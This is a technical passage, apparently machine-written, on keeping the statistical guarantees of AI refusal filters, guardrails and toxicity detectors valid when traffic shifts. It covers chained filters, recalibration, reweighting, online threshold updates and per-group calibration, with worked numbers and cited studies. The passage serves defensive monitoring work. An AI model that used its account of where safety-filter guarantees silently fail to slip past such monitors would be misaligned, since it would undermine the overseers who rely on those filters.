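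A high-probability guarantee changes in the same way, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the new risk is at most β + d. Because the argument holds for any fixed thresholds, it also covers every stage of a chain at once, with V_max·d in place of d. An earlier bound by Angelopoulos and colleagues lets each calibration case have its own distribution, but it adds up the distances for all the cases, so for a single shift with 500 cases it allows an increase of 500·d.

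A real shift can come close to the limit of d. Suppose a filter refuses 5% of requests, and then a new application begins supplying a tenth of the traffic. If the filter refuses every request from that application, the overall refusal rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%, just under the bound of 15%.

Most shifts do less damage, because only changes that affect the loss matter. For a single refusal filter, two populations with the same distribution of scores have the same refusal rate, however different their texts are. The provider can replace d with the largest gap between the old and new score distributions, and can estimate that gap without labels. More simply, it can count refusals in production. Misses are harder to monitor, because someone has to check whether the requests that passed were harmful.

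### When only the cases reaching stage two change

Monitoring the incoming requests isn't enough to tell whether a filter chain's guarantee still holds. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests a day, with budgets of 10% for stage 1 and 5% for stage 2. The provider replaces the harm rater and recalibrates stage 1, which again refuses exactly 1,000 requests. The traffic and λ₂ stay the same.

The two raters agree on only 600 of the 1,000 refusals. So 400 requests that the old rater stopped now reach stage 2, and 400 others that used to reach it now stop at stage 1. The requests that now reach stage 2 for the first time are mostly technical questions, on which the language model is uncertain, and 300 of them score above λ₂, compared with only 20 of the 400 they replaced.

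| | Old harm rater | New harm rater |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at stage 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reached stage 2 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Refused at stage 2 | 500 | 780 |
| Stage 2 refusals as a share of all requests | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The distance between the old and new groups of 9,000 is 400/9,000, or 4.4%. Among the cases that reach stage 2, the refusal rate rises 3.1 points, from 5.6% to 8.7%, which is within the bound. A monitor that compares incoming requests would detect no shift, and neither would one that counts refusals at stage 1.

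To restore the guarantee here, the provider can score the original calibration cases with the new rater and recalculate λ₂, without collecting new requests. In general, a change at one stage requires recalibrating that stage and every later one.

A change at an early stage can also break a limit on the error rate *among the cases that remain*. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), on controlling the risk of reasoning models under a limited computing budget, shows that this error rate rises if an earlier threshold removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the incorrect ones. For example, if 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the threshold removes one wrong answer and 36 right ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 9/63, or 14.3%.

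### What happened when thresholds moved to new data

Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training language models. They then measured false alarms on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. The 12% to 27% range is for one detector, MTK, on four language models. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the true rate somewhat above 5%, but they calculate that chance alone would rarely push it above about 9%.

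Part of the cause was that MTK compares each prompt with a reference set that includes other Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts therefore scored low, which made the threshold too low for real users. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on a larger sample from ToxicChat, the false-alarm rate on separate ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds set on ToxicChat samples of the original size also gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold, so the larger sample did not explain the improvement.

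Two related tests found failures that were just as large:

- *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved thresholds between two datasets for models that process images and text. The false-alarm rate missed its 5% target in 20 of 32 configurations and reached 79% in the worst one. Recalibration on harmless cases from the new dataset met the study's criterion in every configuration.
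- *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents based on text similarity. Its thresholds raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies for each of two models. With new request templates and source formats, they flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. If the replies had been independent draws from one population, a threshold above all 192 calibration scores would have had a true false-alarm rate below 1.6% with 95% probability.

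These three tests compared measured rates with a target and did not transfer a finite-sample guarantee. Bista and colleagues transferred one for email filters, a conformal limit of 1% on false alarms. A filter based on the language model BERT, calibrated on legitimate emails from the company Enron, flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another public collection. A filter using GPT-4o, calibrated on that other collection, flagged 1.7% of the legitimate Enron emails. In three other transfers, the rate was at most 0.8%.

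The email results also show how loose the distance bound can be. A simple text classifier could identify the source of an email with 97.7% accuracy, so d was probably close to 1, and a bound of 1% + d would allow almost any false-alarm rate. Yet the false-alarm rates rose by at most about a percentage point in those five transfers.

The clearest test of a high-probability guarantee comes from medical imaging. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) set a separate threshold for each of 12 organs in a model that marks organs in CT scans. The loss was the share of an organ's volume that the model missed, with a target of 10% and δ = 10%. On held-out scans from the original dataset, AMOS, the loss for each organ met the target in at least 95% of the random splits.

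When thresholds from 236 AMOS scans were applied to 163 scans from a second dataset, RAOS, the average missed share exceeded the 10% target for seven of the 12 organs. It rose from 6.3% to 29.7% for the duodenum and from 6.4% to 14.3% for the right kidney. The bladder, liver and stomach stayed within the target with useful thresholds. The two adrenal glands also did, but with a threshold of 0, at which the model marks the entire scan and so can't miss anything.

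Counting failures can be misleading after a shift. When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated on only 59 AMOS scans, the typical number of organs over the target fell from seven to two. The smaller sample required more conservative thresholds, which mark more of each scan, and this happened to offset part of the shift.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the provider knows how the traffic has changed, old cases can still be useful. Let w(x) be the ratio between how common an input x is in the new traffic and how common it was in the calibration traffic. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each calibration loss by this ratio and choose, for a new input x,

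λ̂(x) = the lowest λ with (w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) ≤ β

This restores the full expectation guarantee as long as the provider knows the ratio and the correct label for a given input follows the same distribution as before. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the case of an estimated ratio as an open problem.

Weighting the calibration cases to match new traffic reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 450 of 500 calibration requests are in English and 50 in Spanish, but the new traffic is half and half. Each case is weighted by the ratio of its language's share of new traffic to its share of the calibration set, which is 0.56 for English and 5 for Spanish. The effective sample size is commonly calculated as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, so the 500 cases carry about as much information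 as 180 equally weighted ones. With a 5% target, the rule allows only four errors if they are all on Spanish requests, compared with 24 errors without weights. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their bound for non-monotone losses in a similar way and note that large ratios may require larger samples.

Non-exchangeable conformal risk control doesn't require the ratio. Farinhas and colleagues let the provider choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example giving recent cases more weight. The rule is

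λ̂ = the lowest λ with (w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ β

and its guarantee has an added error term:

E[loss on a new case] ≤ β + B·(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the sequence of cases and the distribution of the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the rule meets the original target.

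Suppose the traffic shifted by d = 10% just before the last 100 of 500 independent cases. With equal weights, the added term can be as large as 16 percentage points. If each case has 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, that limit falls to about 7 points. But the total weight can never exceed 99, however many cases the provider collects, so the imaginary case alone contributes at least 1%. The method therefore cannot meet a target below 1%.

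In a simulation with two abrupt changes and a 20% target, ordinary conformal risk control had an average risk of 24.6%, and the weighted version had 19.6%. With gradual drift, the figures were 22.5% and 18.2%. These averages support the weighted version for slow or occasional change, but the provider normally doesn't know the distances, so can't put a number on the guaranteed risk.

### Adjusting the threshold after every decision

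Online adjustment drops the assumption of a stable population altogether. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed such a method for conformal prediction in 2021, and later work extended the idea to other risks. In its simplest form, the provider observes the loss L_t at each decision and moves the threshold by a small step η:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η·(L_t − β)

A refusal raises the threshold and a pass lowers it slightly. Adding up all the steps over T decisions shows that

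average loss = β + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(ηT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise far above 1, because the filter then refuses nothing and the threshold falls. With η = 0.01 and a starting threshold of 0.9, the average loss is at most β + 11/T. After 1,000 decisions, this bound is 1.1 percentage points above the target.

The calculation does not depend on where the cases came from, so it holds for any sequence of requests, including one that changes in response to the filter. It also holds for each stage of a refusal chain separately, even while the earlier thresholds are changing, because a stage with a high enough threshold has no loss.

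The bound covers only the long-run average, so a filter can refuse none of the first 900 requests and half of the next 100 and still have an average refusal rate of 5%. The provider also needs to know the loss after each decision. It knows this automatically for refusals, but for misses somebody has to label the requests that passed, most of which are harmless. The threshold update must also go in the opposite direction for misses.

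### Calibrating again on fresh cases

A new calibration set from current traffic restores the original guarantee without an estimate of the shift. The provider must first freeze the scores, then draw the sample from the traffic that the filter will receive and label it wherever the loss depends on a label. The guarantee then lasts until the next change. With a high-probability guarantee at δ = 5%, a provider who recalibrates every month should expect up to one bad threshold every 20 months on average.

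Adhikary and colleagues measured how many local scans the CT model needed to meet two conditions. The missed share had to be within the target on held-out RAOS scans, and at least half of the volume that the model marked had to be correct. The second condition excludes thresholds that meet the target by marking everything. The table shows the results for six of the organs.

| Rule | 10% target | 5% target | 10% target, adjusted for all 12 organs together |
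|---|---|---|---|
| Betting bound | 25 | 50–80 | 50–60 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 30–40 | 60–100, and never for the right kidney | 60–100 |
| Conformal risk control | 10–15 | 25 | not tested |

Conformal risk control needed the fewest scans because it gives only the expectation guarantee. With 25 scans, the betting bound produced useful thresholds, but those from Hoeffding–Bentkus were so cautious that for five of the six organs at most 1% of the marked volume was correct. The betting bound does better when losses vary little between patients, so we should not expect the same advantage for a filter whose losses are 0 or 1.

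The figure of 25 scans also applies only to the six easier organs, a group Adhikary and colleagues defined as those that met both conditions with 25 scans and the betting bound. The pancreas needed about 40 scans and the oesophagus about 80, while the duodenum, gallbladder and both adrenal glands never met the conditions with up to 100. For those four, the provider needs a better model, since recalibration can't improve the scores. All the local scans came from one site, so a provider with more varied traffic may need more data.

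### Why a group can fare much worse than the average

If a group makes up a share π of the traffic, its error rate can be as high as β/π while the filter still meets its overall target β. The filter can then miss the target if the group's share changes. Suppose the target is 5%, and a filter refuses every request from a group that makes up 4% of traffic and about 1% of all other requests. If the group grows to 10% of traffic, the overall refusal rate rises to about 11%, even though the filter treats each group as before.

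Calibrating each group separately solves both problems. If every group has an error rate of at most 5%, so does any mixture of the groups, even if their proportions change. This works only if the provider can identify a request's group before deciding what to do with it, and the population within each group stays the same.

More groups require more calibration data. The table lists the smallest calibration sets that can meet a 5% target for losses of 0 or 1, assuming no errors in the sample.

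| Guarantee | Cases per group | Total for 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation, for each group | 19 | 380 |
| 95% confidence, for each group | 59 | 1,180 |
| 95% confidence, for all 20 groups together | 117 | 2,340 |

These totals assume that the provider can collect cases from each group directly. A provider sampling requests at random would need about 5,900 of them to find 59 cases from a group that makes up 1% of traffic. The CT study avoided this problem because every scan that contained all 12 organs provided a case for each of them.

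A provider who doesn't want different thresholds for different groups can calculate a threshold for each group and apply the highest one to everybody. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps every expected loss within its target if all the losses fall as the threshold rises. This approach needs as much data as using separate thresholds, and it filters less strictly for most groups than separate thresholds would.

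Even a group guarantee averages over the group's members. In image segmentation, the risk can vary substantially from one image to another (*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, 2025). With 25 local CT scans, conformal risk control kept the average missed share below 10% for each organ that had a useful threshold, but for one organ the model missed more than 10% in 17.4% of individual cases. With the betting bound, the highest percentage of such cases for any organ was 1.0%. If large individual errors matter most, the provider can set the loss to 1 when the missed share in a case exceeds 10% and to 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control then limits the share of patients with an error that large, rather than the average size of the error.
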